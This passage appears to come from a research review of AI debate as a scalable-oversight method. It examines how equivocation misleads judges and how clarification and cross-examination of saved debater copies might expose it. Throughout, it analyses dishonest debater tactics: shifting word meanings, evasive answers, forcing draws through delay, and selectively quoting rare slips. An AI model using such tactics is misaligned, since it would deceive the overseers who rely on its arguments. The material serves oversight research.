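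Models can struggle to find the other reading of a sentence even when they have only that sentence to consider. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) covers 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences, each with some context. Open-weight models were overconfident when classifying sentences as ambiguous and often failed to find the alternative meaning. When explicitly asked to interpret the ambiguity, they tended to produce far-fetched readings. A model judge that did this might accuse an honest debater of exploiting a reading that no one would have thought of. Larger models and those trained to reason did better, so current frontier models may have less trouble.

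Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested whether equivocation can make a model give up a correct answer. They first asked a factual question and continued only if the model answered correctly. They then stated a false answer without any argument and dropped the cases in which the model accepted it. In the remaining cases, the model read up to three arguments for the false answer, all using the same type of fallacy, and answered the question again after each. The figures give the percentage of these cases in which the model had not switched to the false answer by the end.

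| Model | Equivocation | Average over ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29.4 | 77.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8 | 89.5 |

The Llama models did far worse against equivocation than against the average fallacy. Larger models were more resistant overall, but the largest was hardly better against equivocation than the smallest. All six models are old by 2026 standards, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how a judge that a developer would use now would perform. Shen and colleagues also supplied invented facts for all ten kinds of fallacy, and these may have persuaded the models more than the shifts of meaning did. The gap between equivocation and the other fallacies is therefore more informative than the score for equivocation alone.

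Even a high score doesn't show that a model noticed the equivocation, because the model started with the right answer and could have kept it without finding anything wrong with the argument. Debate judges often can't do this because they don't start with the right answer.

### From noticing the shift to the right verdict

Noticing that "displacement" has two meanings doesn't tell the judge whom to blame, because both debaters in the iceberg debate have used the word. Barnes and colleagues told their judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims, and that a debater should lose if there was compelling evidence that they had lied or misled. This instruction helps a judge who can tell which debater relied on both meanings, but other judges may blame whichever debater used the word last or was accused first.

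To find out which debater relied on both meanings, the judge has to compare an early argument with a defence that may come several rounds later. In OpenAI's structured debates, judges could read the earlier rounds but were supposed to concentrate on the last one and use the others mainly for context. This saves time, but the judge then gives the least attention to the text needed to recognise the shift.

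Pointing out the shift doesn't guarantee that the judge will see why it matters. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could explain that the opponent's argument first needed total displacement to increase, but the opponent was now defending only an increase in displacement due to the ice. Barnes and colleagues thought this might sometimes work, but found it unreliable in practice. They describe the point as tricky to make in so little space, so the explanation may have been too compressed, or the judges may have understood the shift without seeing that the conclusion depended on it.

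Models also struggle to tell a suspicious pattern from a real error. Citing an authority is reasonable only if the person is an expert on the subject, so an argument about climate change can be sound if it cites a climatologist but fallacious if it cites a talk-show host. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, used a model to write sound arguments that followed the same patterns as common fallacies. Human annotators agreed that 53 of a sample of 56 were sound. When asked to name the fallacy in each argument or answer that there was none, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 37.6% of the model-written arguments, compared with 24.1% of the ordinary non-fallacious comments in the original dataset.

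The size of this effect depends on what the models are asked. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it was, Sonnet 5 flagged the look-alikes less often than the ordinary comments. The models also had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, which a debate judge would normally be allowed to use. The test covered fallacies such as false dilemmas and appeals to authority, but not equivocation. But if models treat double meanings in the same way, a judge could correctly notice that "displacement" is ambiguous and then reject the honest debater's sound argument.

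## Asking for clarification when the judge can read only a little

An honest debater who suspects that "displacement" has two meanings can help the judge see this in two ways. The debater can ask the opponent which meaning they intend, then attack whichever step fails on that meaning. Or the debater can attack a step first, wait for the opponent to settle on a meaning while defending that step, and show that this meaning breaks a different step. Barnes and colleagues considered both approaches and warn that either may take more attention than the judge has available.

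### Asking first or attacking first

Asking first works well if a term has two readings and the honest debater knows both. In the iceberg debate, the question "Does 'the iceberg' include the air?" takes about 35 characters. If the opponent answers no, the honest debater can dispute the claim that the tub overflows. If the opponent answers yes, the honest debater can dispute the claim that the displacement increases. The judge also has a written answer to compare with the opponent's later claims.

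Objecting to both steps at once is not enough, because only one objection goes forward. Barnes and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the dishonest debater chooses which one. The honest debater therefore needs to know the intended reading before deciding which step to object to.

Asking has drawbacks, though. The judge has to read the question and the answer, remember the answer, and apply it to an argument that may come a round later. The opponent may also stall by pretending not to understand, as in the exchange about unevenly frozen ice. Even a cooperative answer, such as "I mean the displacement caused by its weight," may contain another word that needs a definition.

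Attacking first avoids the clarifying question but makes the judge's task harder, because the judge has to compare what the original argument needed with what the opponent is defending now, and see why the difference matters. The one-sentence explanation that Barnes and colleagues suggest for the iceberg debate is about 220 characters long, which nearly fills the space their rules gave a debater for all the objections in a round. It leaves no room to explain how the displacement due to the ice can rise while the total stays the same, which is probably the explanation that a judge who knows little physics needs most.

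The judge may also find this objection unfair. By this stage, the debate is about whether the iceberg's displacement increases, and it does on the reading the opponent now defends. The honest debater is asking the judge to rule against a true claim because the opponent used the same words differently in an earlier round.

### What the 2020 limits left room for

The rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020 had tight limits:

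| Part of the debate | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| One argument, including the claim it supports | 250 characters |
| All of a debater's objections to the other's argument | 250 characters |
| Time for the judge to read the debate and decide | 10 minutes at most |
| Correct verdicts | More than 90% |

An argument of 250 characters is roughly 40 words. The team set a high accuracy target because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, and because checking such a target was faster than running statistical comparisons with other ways of informing the judge.

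Debaters could save some space by numbering a piece of text and using the number afterwards, and the judge could trust that each number referred to exactly the text shown. This prevents debaters from misquoting the text, but they can still equivocate.

Barnes and colleagues don't calculate how much clarification these limits allow, but here is a rough illustration. Suppose a phrase, roughly like "the displacement due to the iceberg", involves four independent choices of meaning with two options each. It then has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings. One yes/no question settles each choice, so four questions can identify the intended reading.

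When a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent, the 2020 rules allow 200 characters for the question and 200 for the answer. If the same limits applied to questions inside the debate, the four exchanges could take up to 4 × (200 + 200) = 1,600 characters, which is more than six times the length of the argument they clarify.

Whether the judge has time for this depends on how many arguments need it. A judge who reads 240 words a minute, at six characters a word including the space, reads 1,440 characters a minute. The four exchanges would then take a little over a minute, which the judge can spare once. But if both debaters make one argument in each of three rounds, clarifying all six could take 9,600 characters, or nearly seven minutes. The arguments and objections could take another 3,000 characters, or about two minutes. That would leave the judge just over a minute to think, and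 most people read physics more slowly than this.

These figures are upper limits. Most questions can be much shorter than 200 characters, and an honest debater who understands the subject may see that only one of the four choices matters, as in the iceberg debate. With *n* independent two-way choices, there are 2ⁿ possible interpretations but only *n* questions to ask, so the amount of text the judge must read grows far more slowly than the number of interpretations. However, the honest debater has to know what the choices are, and the answers must not need clarification themselves. Some concepts stay ambiguous in any text short enough for the judge to read, a limit that complexity theory makes precise. Barnes and colleagues therefore moved the questioning out of the main debate, so that the judge would read only the exchanges a debater chose to show.

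### Longer debates

If debaters can't settle what they mean because they lack space, a longer debate might help. Several experiments between 2022 and 2024 varied the length of debates or the chance to reply, mostly with questions about short stories.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave human judges one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. The judges could also skim the story (for 90 seconds, according to Michael and colleagues). The arguments didn't make them more accurate. Neither side could respond to the other, so no one could challenge an ambiguous phrase.

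*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round in which professional writers countered the existing arguments. The judges were the 16 best of 32 in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment, with access to the story and selected quotations from it. They could abstain, and the payments initially made abstaining worthwhile only if they were less than about 60% sure.

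Judges were right 74.8% of the time when they saw no arguments, 72.8% when they read the first arguments, and 72.2% when they also read the counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Lack of time probably doesn't explain this result. In the pilot, the better judges typically spent 73 seconds on the first arguments and 56 seconds on the counter-arguments. Most counter-arguments also responded to the argument they were meant to rebut. In a sample that the team checked, 90% of those for the correct answer clearly did so, as did 85% of those for the incorrect answer. But the debate ended after the counter-arguments, so a writer accused of using a word in two senses never had to say which sense they meant, and the judge couldn't ask.

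The arguments may also have added little because the judges could look at the story themselves. When judges have no access to the story, even a debate without replies can help. Anthropic tried such debates with language models in 2023, after earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents or stay coherent over several rounds. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. A model judge was right 73.1% of the time before training and 77.7% after, compared with about 67% for a judge that saw only the question and the two answers.

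Kenton and colleagues tested length directly, with language models as debaters and judges. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy across nine sets of questions, including some on mathematics, science and logic. They regard this as a mildly negative sign for debate, but point out that they had not trained the debaters. A trained debater might learn to use later rounds to attack what the opponent said earlier, which is necessary for exposing equivocation. An untrained debater that uses the extra rounds to restate its case gives the judge more to read without making any term clearer.

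### Letting the judge ask

Judges know what is confusing them, so letting them ask questions may be more efficient. Michael and colleagues decided to allow this after trying debates in which the judge only read. In those pilots, judges sometimes had basic confusions that neither debater addressed. Debaters weren't sure whether they had refuted a point and could end up arguing it again. Honest debaters also tended to overestimate how clear their case was and to stop too early.

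In the main experiment, the judge could write up to 750 characters in each turn, either to ask questions or to explain how they understood the debate so far. The judge also gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. To discourage needlessly long debates, the team scored judges as follows:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability that the judge finally assigned to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The penalty was small enough that, for a judge who was 90% confident, another round was worthwhile if it would raise that confidence by two percentage points. The debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

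In one published debate, the judge asked what a phrase referred to. The debaters disagreed over why Pashkov, a Russian spy, had sold weapons to some Cubans. The honest debater argued that Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and quoted a passage in which they blamed "a fat little Russian". The judge asked whether this was Pashkov, and the debater replied with a quotation in which Pashkov calls himself short and fat. The judge had given the correct answer a probability of 30% when asking the question, and raised it to 60% after reading the replies and to 99% a round later. The replies also dealt with other questions, so the increase wasn't necessarily due to this one.

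The exchange was short because the debater could prove what the phrase meant by quoting the story, and the software had verified the quotation. In the iceberg debate, the judge would have only the opponent's answer, with no evidence that the opponent meant the same thing when first using the phrase.

Judges in this experiment did much better than unaided guessing, but the experiment doesn't show how much their questions helped. Compared with the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, the debates could also continue for longer, and the judges couldn't read the story themselves. Any of these changes could have made debate more useful.

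The consultancies suggest that questions are of limited use without an opponent. Judges could also question human consultants, and did so over an average of four rounds, but dishonest consultants still deceived them 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, the judge had failed to get important evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Participants pointed out that when a judge asks for evidence supporting the other answer, a dishonest consultant can say there isn't any. In a debate, the opponent can produce that evidence. If an opponent can check claims about meaning in a similar way, a clarifying question should be more useful in a debate than in a consultancy.

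*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters, and people judged the debates without seeing the story the questions were about. In the static version, judges read a finished transcript. In the interactive version, they could comment or ask for clarification after each round. The team selected 21 judges from 30 recruits and gave each 47 questions in the final test. Debate raised accuracy to 88%, from 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. Judges did equally well in the static and interactive versions.

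Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since judges can use questions to direct the debate towards whatever they are least sure about. One possible explanation is that each debater had only 150 words per round for three rounds, so answering questions left fewer words for the argument. The debaters may also have been too weak to give useful answers. Judges most often reached a wrong verdict because the honest debater argued poorly, usually with badly chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues had a similar problem with an earlier version of GPT-4, which was hard to prompt for new evidence. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material was repeated, compared with 3% in debates between people.

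Kenton and colleagues cite this result as their reason for not testing interactive debate, so their model judges could ask questions only in consultancies. But Khan and colleagues had used only questions about stories, where a judge mostly lacks facts that a debater can quote. On the mathematics and science questions in Kenton and colleagues' study, a judge might instead need to know what a term means, and asking the debaters could be more useful. The models are also old by now, and a debater that can follow a long exchange and answer precisely might make better use of a judge's questions than GPT-4-Turbo did.

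### How often meaning was the problem

Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of every wrong verdict in the debates between people. They could assign several causes to the same debate. The most relevant are:

| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater used the available evidence poorly | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% |
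| The dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition | 29% |
| The judge ended the debate after one round | 25% |
| The judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 17% |
| The question depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 4% |

The percentages fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so the 8% represents two debates. The 8% also describes the question rather than the debaters' behaviour, so it isn't the rate at which equivocation succeeds. If a judge ignored an honest debater who pointed out a change of meaning, the team might have recorded this as a missed argument. If nobody noticed the change, it might not appear in the analysis. Participants also rated how much each debater argued about facts and how much about semantics, but a debater who asks for a definition and one who exploits a loose term could both score highly for semantics.

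The judges who stopped after one round could have asked a question but chose not to. Michael and colleagues suggest that the effort of judging another round may have discouraged them, in addition to the small score penalty. They propose requiring at least one more round after the first, and after any round in which the judge changes their mind. This rule would give the honest debater time to challenge an ambiguous claim that had just persuaded the judge.

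The choice of questions also limits what these experiments can show about ambiguity. Michael and colleagues used only questions on which all the readers with unlimited time agreed, and Khan and colleagues also required those readers to rate the answer as unambiguous. This removes many disputes over what the question means, though debaters can still equivocate in their arguments. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to genuine debate, but they did not report accuracy separately for them.

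The clearest evidence in this group that double meanings mislead judges is the TruthfulQA errors that Kenton and colleagues examined. Those errors again involved ambiguous questions, and the judges couldn't ask what anything meant. None of these experiments compared debates with and without a deliberate change of meaning, so they can't show whether a clarifying question helps judges catch one.

### Leaving the question undecided

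A judge who runs out of time before a term becomes clear could decline to choose a winner. Parrish and colleagues tested this by changing the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Among judges who had read the arguments and counter-arguments, wrong verdicts fell from 20.7% to 13.3%, but correct ones also fell, from 72.2% to 64.7%. In the static debates run by Khan and colleagues, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. That would meet the 90% target that Barnes and colleagues set, though on easier material and only after dropping about a third of the questions.

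Abstaining has a drawback when the verdicts are used for training. If training rewards a draw more than a loss, a debater that has the wrong answer and can't win has a reason to keep its terms unclear until the judge's ten minutes are over. Barnes and colleagues list forcing a draw through delay or confusion as a possible dishonest strategy.

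## Cross-examining an earlier copy of the debater

A dishonest debater who gets a clarifying question late in a debate already knows which step is under attack and can choose the meaning that protects it. With AI debaters, the honest side can question a copy of the opponent saved before the opponent knew where the debate was going. Barnes and colleagues call this cross-examination.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Barnes recalled that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they would need. This was unworkable, because an opponent can always ask about something the list doesn't cover. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning an earlier copy of the debater, which doesn't know what happened later in the debate. The debater then has to answer only the questions the opponent asks.

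### How the questioning works

The procedure has five steps.

1. A debater makes a statement, and the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent chooses this statement and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that came after its own statement.
4. The opponent can ask about ten times. A new copy answers each time, and the copies can't communicate.
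5. The opponent may quote one question and its answer to the judge, in place of an argument.

Only the last step takes up the judge's time. Ten exchanges of the maximum length total 4,000 characters, but the judge reads only 400 of them. The opponent can also question the copy's answers. If a copy explains "displacement" as "the displacement caused by its weight", the opponent can ask what "weight" means without the judge having to follow the exchange.

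Saving a copy is easy with a language model. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), it is enough to query the same model with messages from the debate removed from its context. That paper and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also use "cross-examination" in a different sense, for formal protocols in which a debater challenges a step of a computation.

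*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a variant in which a debater erases the opponent's memory of the debate and asks it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. For detecting equivocation, asking about meaning seems safer, because a debater who answers "true" to "The iceberg's displacement increases" could still claim later to have meant only the ice.

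Barnes told Filan that the team wanted to define a statement's meaning by how its writer would have clarified it immediately after writing it. This gives even a phrase like "the displacement due to the iceberg" a definite meaning. If the debater had no clear meaning in mind, the copies will probably give different answers, and the opponent can show this too.

### Settling the primes and the iceberg

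In the primes debate, the honest debater asks the copy what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". In Barnes and colleagues' example, the copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. That range contains only one prime, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count of two and objected that the two ranges overlap.

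In the iceberg example, the honest debater asks the earlier copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. It asks several times to find the most common answer.

| Most common answer | Step to attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | "So the water spills over" | More ice under water doesn't mean that the total displacement has increased |
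| The ice and the air | "Its displacement increases" | The air escapes instead of sinking with the ice, and the total stays the same |
| Neither, or no clear answer | None yet | The honest debater rephrases the question, then quotes the answer if it is still evasive |

In the first two cases, the honest debater can also quote the answer if the opponent later changes its reading of the phrase. The judge can then compare two short statements about the same phrase, which is easier than inferring from the argument what the opponent meant in an earlier round.

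Even with saved copies, the honest debater should ask before objecting. Otherwise the opponent could plan from the start to mean only the ice, answer every question accordingly, and send forward the objection to "its displacement increases". That claim is true on the reading the opponent has given all along, so the honest debater would have no inconsistency to quote.

The honest debater may not realise until several rounds later that a phrase matters. By then it is too late to ask the live opponent what the phrase meant, but the saved copy dates from before those rounds, so it can't choose the meaning that fits its later argument.

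### Why keeping both meanings should fail

The case for cross-examination against equivocation is as follows:

1. The dishonest argument has no single reading on which every step holds.
2. A saved copy has to say which reading it meant without knowing which step the opponent will attack.
3. The copies therefore either settle on one reading or give conflicting answers.
4. If they settle on one, at least one step fails on that reading, and the honest debater can attack it.
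5. If they conflict, the honest debater can show the judge the conflict.
6. The judge treats a conflict that matters to the argument as evidence of dishonesty.

If all of this holds, the dishonest debater loses either way. A debater with a sound argument can choose the reading on which its steps hold and repeat it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes a more general case for commitments, because consistency should usually favour whoever describes the true state of the world. Suppose two debaters disagree about a picture, and the judge can look at only one pixel. One says a brown patch is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of an otherwise white cat. The second claim implies white fur around the patch, so a brown pixel there would count against it.

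The argument depends on the copy not knowing what comes later in the debate, but the question itself may provide a clue. "Are you sure you only meant the ice?" suggests that the inference is about to be challenged, while a neutral choice between two readings reveals less. One reader of the write-up by Barnes and colleagues worried that, in the version for human teams, a teammate could guess how the debate would develop and match the answer given later. An AI copy might be able to do this too, and a more capable one would probably do it better.

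The honest debater also has to know which step is false once the meaning is clear. In the iceberg debate, this is easy for someone who understands buoyancy. Cross-examination doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, whose terms may all be clear already. Barnes and Christiano's rules included cross-examination when they reported this problem, and they said they had no fix for it.

### Evasive answers and obscure questions

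A copy may refuse to choose any reading. Barnes and colleagues consider this the main threat to their argument, but they expect a debater will have to say something specific to make a case. If a copy won't say whether a claim is true, the opponent can quote the refusal when the debater later relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues still think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

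In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can make evasion difficult by asking for a number. With the figures used earlier, the iceberg displaces 720 cubic centimetres before the air escapes if only the ice counts, and 920 if the air counts too. A copy that answers "I mean displacement in the normal sense" still has to choose between the two numbers when asked again. Many technical concepts have no such pair of numbers, though, and a question that separates their meanings may need more than 200 characters.

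Refusing to answer can also be honest. A reader of the 2020 write-up gave the example "Are viruses alive?", where the best response may be that "alive" is too vague for a yes-or-no answer. A dishonest debater could ask an honest copy a question like this and present the refusal as evasive. To recognize this tactic, the judge has to decide whether the question had a reasonable answer, which may require expertise the judge lacks.

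A debater can also ask a question so obscure that even honest copies answer it differently. The example in the same reader discussion is the old puzzle about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Two copies of an honest debater might disagree about it simply because they had never needed an opinion. If every disagreement made a debater lose, opponents would search for such questions instead of discussing the iceberg. The judge therefore has to decide whether the disagreement changes any step of the argument, which brings back part of the difficulty that cross-examination was meant to remove.

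### Honest slips and selective quotation

Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so an honest debater's copies may sometimes contradict each other on an ordinary question too. Barnes and colleagues don't estimate how often this would happen, but a simple calculation gives some idea.

Suppose a phrase has two readings. Each copy independently gives one of them with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. The answers to *k* questions show both readings unless all *k* answers are the same, so:

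chance of drawing both readings = 1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Probability of the usual reading | 3 questions | 10 questions | 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 0.80 | 48% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Ten questions will nearly always expose a debater who chooses a reading at random, and will have about a 90% chance of exposing one who gives the same reading in 80% of answers. But an honest debater who slips on 5% of questions will also contradict itself in about 40% of cases. If the opponent asks ten questions about each of three independent phrases, the chance that the honest debater contradicts itself at least once rises to about 79%.

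But the honest debater doesn't need to get both readings from the saved copies. If the opponent is now defending one reading, one answer from a saved copy giving the other is enough to show that it changed position. If copies give that other reading at least half the time, asking ten times has at least a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of producing it.

But a dishonest debater can use the same ten tries to look for a rare slip. Under the 2020 rules, debaters may choose which answer to show, and the judge can't tell whether one copy in ten gave that answer or nine in ten did.

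A possible remedy is to show the judge a count of the answers along with the quotation. An honest debater who slips 5% of the time would usually have a count of 10 to 0 or 9 to 1, and a debater choosing at random would usually be much closer to 5 to 5. The count would add only a few characters, but somebody would have to decide which differently worded answers meant the same thing. It also wouldn't help if the dishonest debater discarded ten questions that produced consistent answers and reported only the eleventh, so the record would have to include every question.

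The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. If developers make a model always choose its most likely next word, identical copies will give the same answer to the same question, and asking ten times reveals no more than asking once. This would prevent random slips by an honest model, but it would also make it easy for a dishonest one to stay consistent. The opponent could still reword the question, but a different answer might then mean only that the question had changed.

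After a slip, an honest debater may still be able to defend its argument by explaining that the steps hold on the reading it usually gives, and that the odd answer plays no part in them. But it has to explain this within a small character limit, and the judge may remember a direct contradiction better than the explanation.

### Whether debaters can predict each other

The idealised argument requires the honest debater to know how the opponent's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume that it does, because the debaters are copies of the same model and so each knows everything the other knows. A reader of the 2020 write-up objected that this doesn't follow, because two identical people racing to solve separate puzzles will each concentrate on their own and won't know what the other has worked out.

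The reply in the discussion was that the debaters could share activations (the intermediate results a neural network computes) as well as trained weights, which would make them more like two outputs from one model than two separate players. The respondent acknowledged a fair amount of uncertainty about this detail. Debaters who can't predict the answers can still learn them by asking, but only if they ask about the right phrase in time.

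The similarity between the debaters may also make training unstable. A dishonest debater does better when its copies agree with each other and the opponent can't predict their answers. But the opponent is also a copy, so whatever helps the dishonest debater's copies agree may also help the opponent predict their answers.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates must make the same move or lose, and they can't agree on a move in secret. The other team can take advantage of any strategy a team settles on. If a team always plays rock, the other team can play paper. If teammates each choose at random, they make different moves two times out of three and lose.

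Barnes and colleagues think that cross-examination, modelled as a game, has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would gain by changing. A model in training might therefore keep switching between ways of answering instead of settling on honest ones. This would matter less if honesty reliably beat every dishonest strategy, since two honest debaters would then have no reason to change. But training was supposed to test whether it does.

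Early in training, both debaters may be dishonest. Barnes and colleagues worry that a judge who recognises only complete honesty gives such debaters no reason to become a little more honest. One reader suggested that cross-examination might help, because the debater who lies more often will tend to get caught first. This depends on judges punishing a lie even when it is irrelevant to the main dispute, which would encourage debaters to hunt for irrelevant lies.

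### Substitutes for human debaters

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team had to find other ways to try the method with people.

**Backtracking.** The human debaters discuss in advance how they would answer questions about their statements. If one of them gives an unexpected answer, the debate goes back to the earlier round, that debater confirms the answer, and they replay from there, so the opponent can make different choices knowing the answer. In the later version by Barnes and Christiano, they return to the point where the disputed term first appeared. If a debate ends without backtracking, each debater must have correctly predicted every answer that mattered, which has much the same effect as committing to the answers beforehand.

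Backtracking relies on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep giving surprising answers so that the debate never ends. Barnes and colleagues accept this risk in an experiment, since they only want to find out how the game would go if AI debaters had saved copies. But debates played this way can't test how well the rules restrain a debater determined to abuse them.

In the first version of this method, Alice and Bob debate, each with a teammate waiting outside. The debaters can write notes about what they mean, which both of them can see but the judge can't. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the current round, Bob's teammate reads the debate and notes up to Bob's original statement and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's teammate then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's teammate. If the guess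 is right, Alice's team wins.

If Bob's answer depends on what happened later, it should differ from his teammate's enough for Alice's teammate to tell them apart. If Bob explained his meaning well in his notes, the two answers should be hard to distinguish. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this method when they published it.

Readers quickly found a flaw. Even a blind guess is right half the time, so a team should challenge whenever its chance of persuading the judge falls below 50%. A dishonest team could do so without any reason to suspect its opponents. This would stop being worthwhile only if false challenges almost never succeeded. Another problem is that the challenger's teammate reads the whole debate, so a team might challenge just to share information.

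One reader suggested dropping the guess. Alice asks a yes/no question, Bob and his teammate both answer it, and Alice wins if their answers differ. But Bob and his teammate could agree to always answer "yes". Another reader suggested reversing one of the questions at random, so that Bob might be asked whether an animal is a dog while his teammate is asked whether it is not a dog. Yes/no questions also expose fewer tricks. In a guessing game, a player can keep changing the secret word to another that fits every clue so far. Asking the player "Do you have a word in mind?" won't reveal this, but asking a teammate to find the word in the player's notes will.

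Barnes and Christiano later simplified the method. A debater's teammate sees the debate only up to the original statement and answers the questions directly, with no guessing. This rewards debaters for writing clear notes about what they mean. The simplified method is closer to questioning a saved copy, but a human teammate may misunderstand the notes, so an inconsistency could come from poor communication instead of equivocation.

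### Cross-examination in competitive debate

Competitive debaters already cross-examine each other, though they have no saved copies to question. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former school debater, describes American policy debate, in which two teams of two argue over a proposal. Each of the four opening speeches lasts eight or nine minutes, and an opponent then questions the speaker for three minutes. Four shorter rebuttals follow, in which nobody may introduce new arguments.

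In policy debate, the questions come straight after a speech, so the speaker has to answer before hearing which points the other team will pursue in its next speech. This provides some of the advantage of questioning a saved copy. But the speaker hears all the questions in order and may work out from the first few where the rest are leading. The questioner also can't erase the speaker's memory and ask again to see if the answer changes.

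The judge also has to listen to every exchange. Four cross-examinations take 12 minutes, which is already over the ten-minute limit for judges in the 2020 rules.

The post recommends that AI researchers borrow more from such formats, but two former competitive debaters replied that human debate is a better guide to how AI debate could fail. One described how speakers adapt to whatever judges reward, for example by talking very fast and misusing impressive phrases. The other noted that human teams must present their entire argument in the opening speeches, while recursive debate is meant for arguments too large to present in full. Giving speakers different roles may also make self-play less useful, because the two sides would no longer be playing the same game.

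A reader of the update by Barnes and Christiano suggested that each debater write a full argument at the start, which the opponent could quote later. The reply was that this works if the argument is short enough to write down. A saved copy of the debater can answer questions about parts of a much larger argument that nobody has written out, which is also why cross-examination increases the power of debate in idealised mathematical models.

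### Evidence from debates and language models

There is little direct evidence that cross-examination helps. Barnes and colleagues report that it seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they give no verdict counts or comparison of similar debates with and without it. In an interview with Filan, Barnes said "experiments" was a slightly strong word for their work, in which they tried out rules, looked for ways to beat them, and then changed the rules. She listed ambiguity among the problems the team thought it had fixed this way. Michael and colleagues also describe the OpenAI work as small-scale experiments on tricky questions.

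This kind of work is good for discovering problems, and the iceberg examples show how a saved answer could expose a change of meaning. But the debaters knew the rules and were supposed to cooperate with the substitute for saved copies, so their success is weak evidence of how often an unfamiliar judge would reach the right verdict against a debater trained to win.

No later published experiment seems to compare judges' accuracy with and without cross-examination of a saved copy of the debater in debates containing deliberate equivocation. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* proposes revisiting the OpenAI work with today's more capable models. Researchers have, however, tested parts of the idea in other settings.

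In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had one language model question another about a factual claim. The examiner asked questions, followed up on the answers if it had more to ask, and then decided whether the claim was correct. The team used 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions. When GPT-3 filled both roles, a single examination caught 65% to 70% of the false claims, depending on the set, compared with 18% to 23% when the team simply asked GPT-3 whether it was sure. Of the claims that the examinations rejected, 18% to 30% were true.

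The follow-up questions may have helped, but some of the measured improvement may be due to majority voting. On one set, the overall F1 score was 78.0 with follow-ups and 68.3 without, but the 78.0 came from a majority vote over three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5.

These results suggest that a model can expose errors by asking about their consequences, though GPT-3 is far behind the models of 2026. They are weaker evidence about equivocation. The model under examination could see its earlier answers, so it was not a saved copy, and it had no opponent whose moves it had to anticipate. Cohen and colleagues also removed ambiguous and unclear claims from the test, the claims that matter most here.

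*Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that checks whether a model's explanation fits its other answers. The system reads the explanation, writes yes/no questions, and records how a consistent model would answer them. It then compares those answers with the ones the model gives. A debater could prepare for cross-examination in a similar way, but an ambiguous explanation may not determine which answer is consistent.

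*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) addresses definitions more directly. It includes a cross-examination stage in which models choose from a list of possible attacks, such as arguing that an opponent's definition is too broad or too narrow. This gives debaters a reason to examine what words mean, but the list covers faults in a single definition and leaves out equivocation, in which a debater switches between two definitions.

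The closest test of the saved-copy procedure is probably *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). After a conversation in which a model may have lied, the researchers asked a yes/no question, recorded the answer, and reset the conversation to the point just after the possible lie. They repeated this with other questions, so no answer could depend on the previous ones. They prepared 48 questions, some about lying, some factual and some ambiguous. But these questions were fixed in advance, while a debater would want to ask which meaning of "iceberg" the opponent had used. The method is also designed to detect lies, and an equivocating debater may never say anything false on the reading it has in mind.

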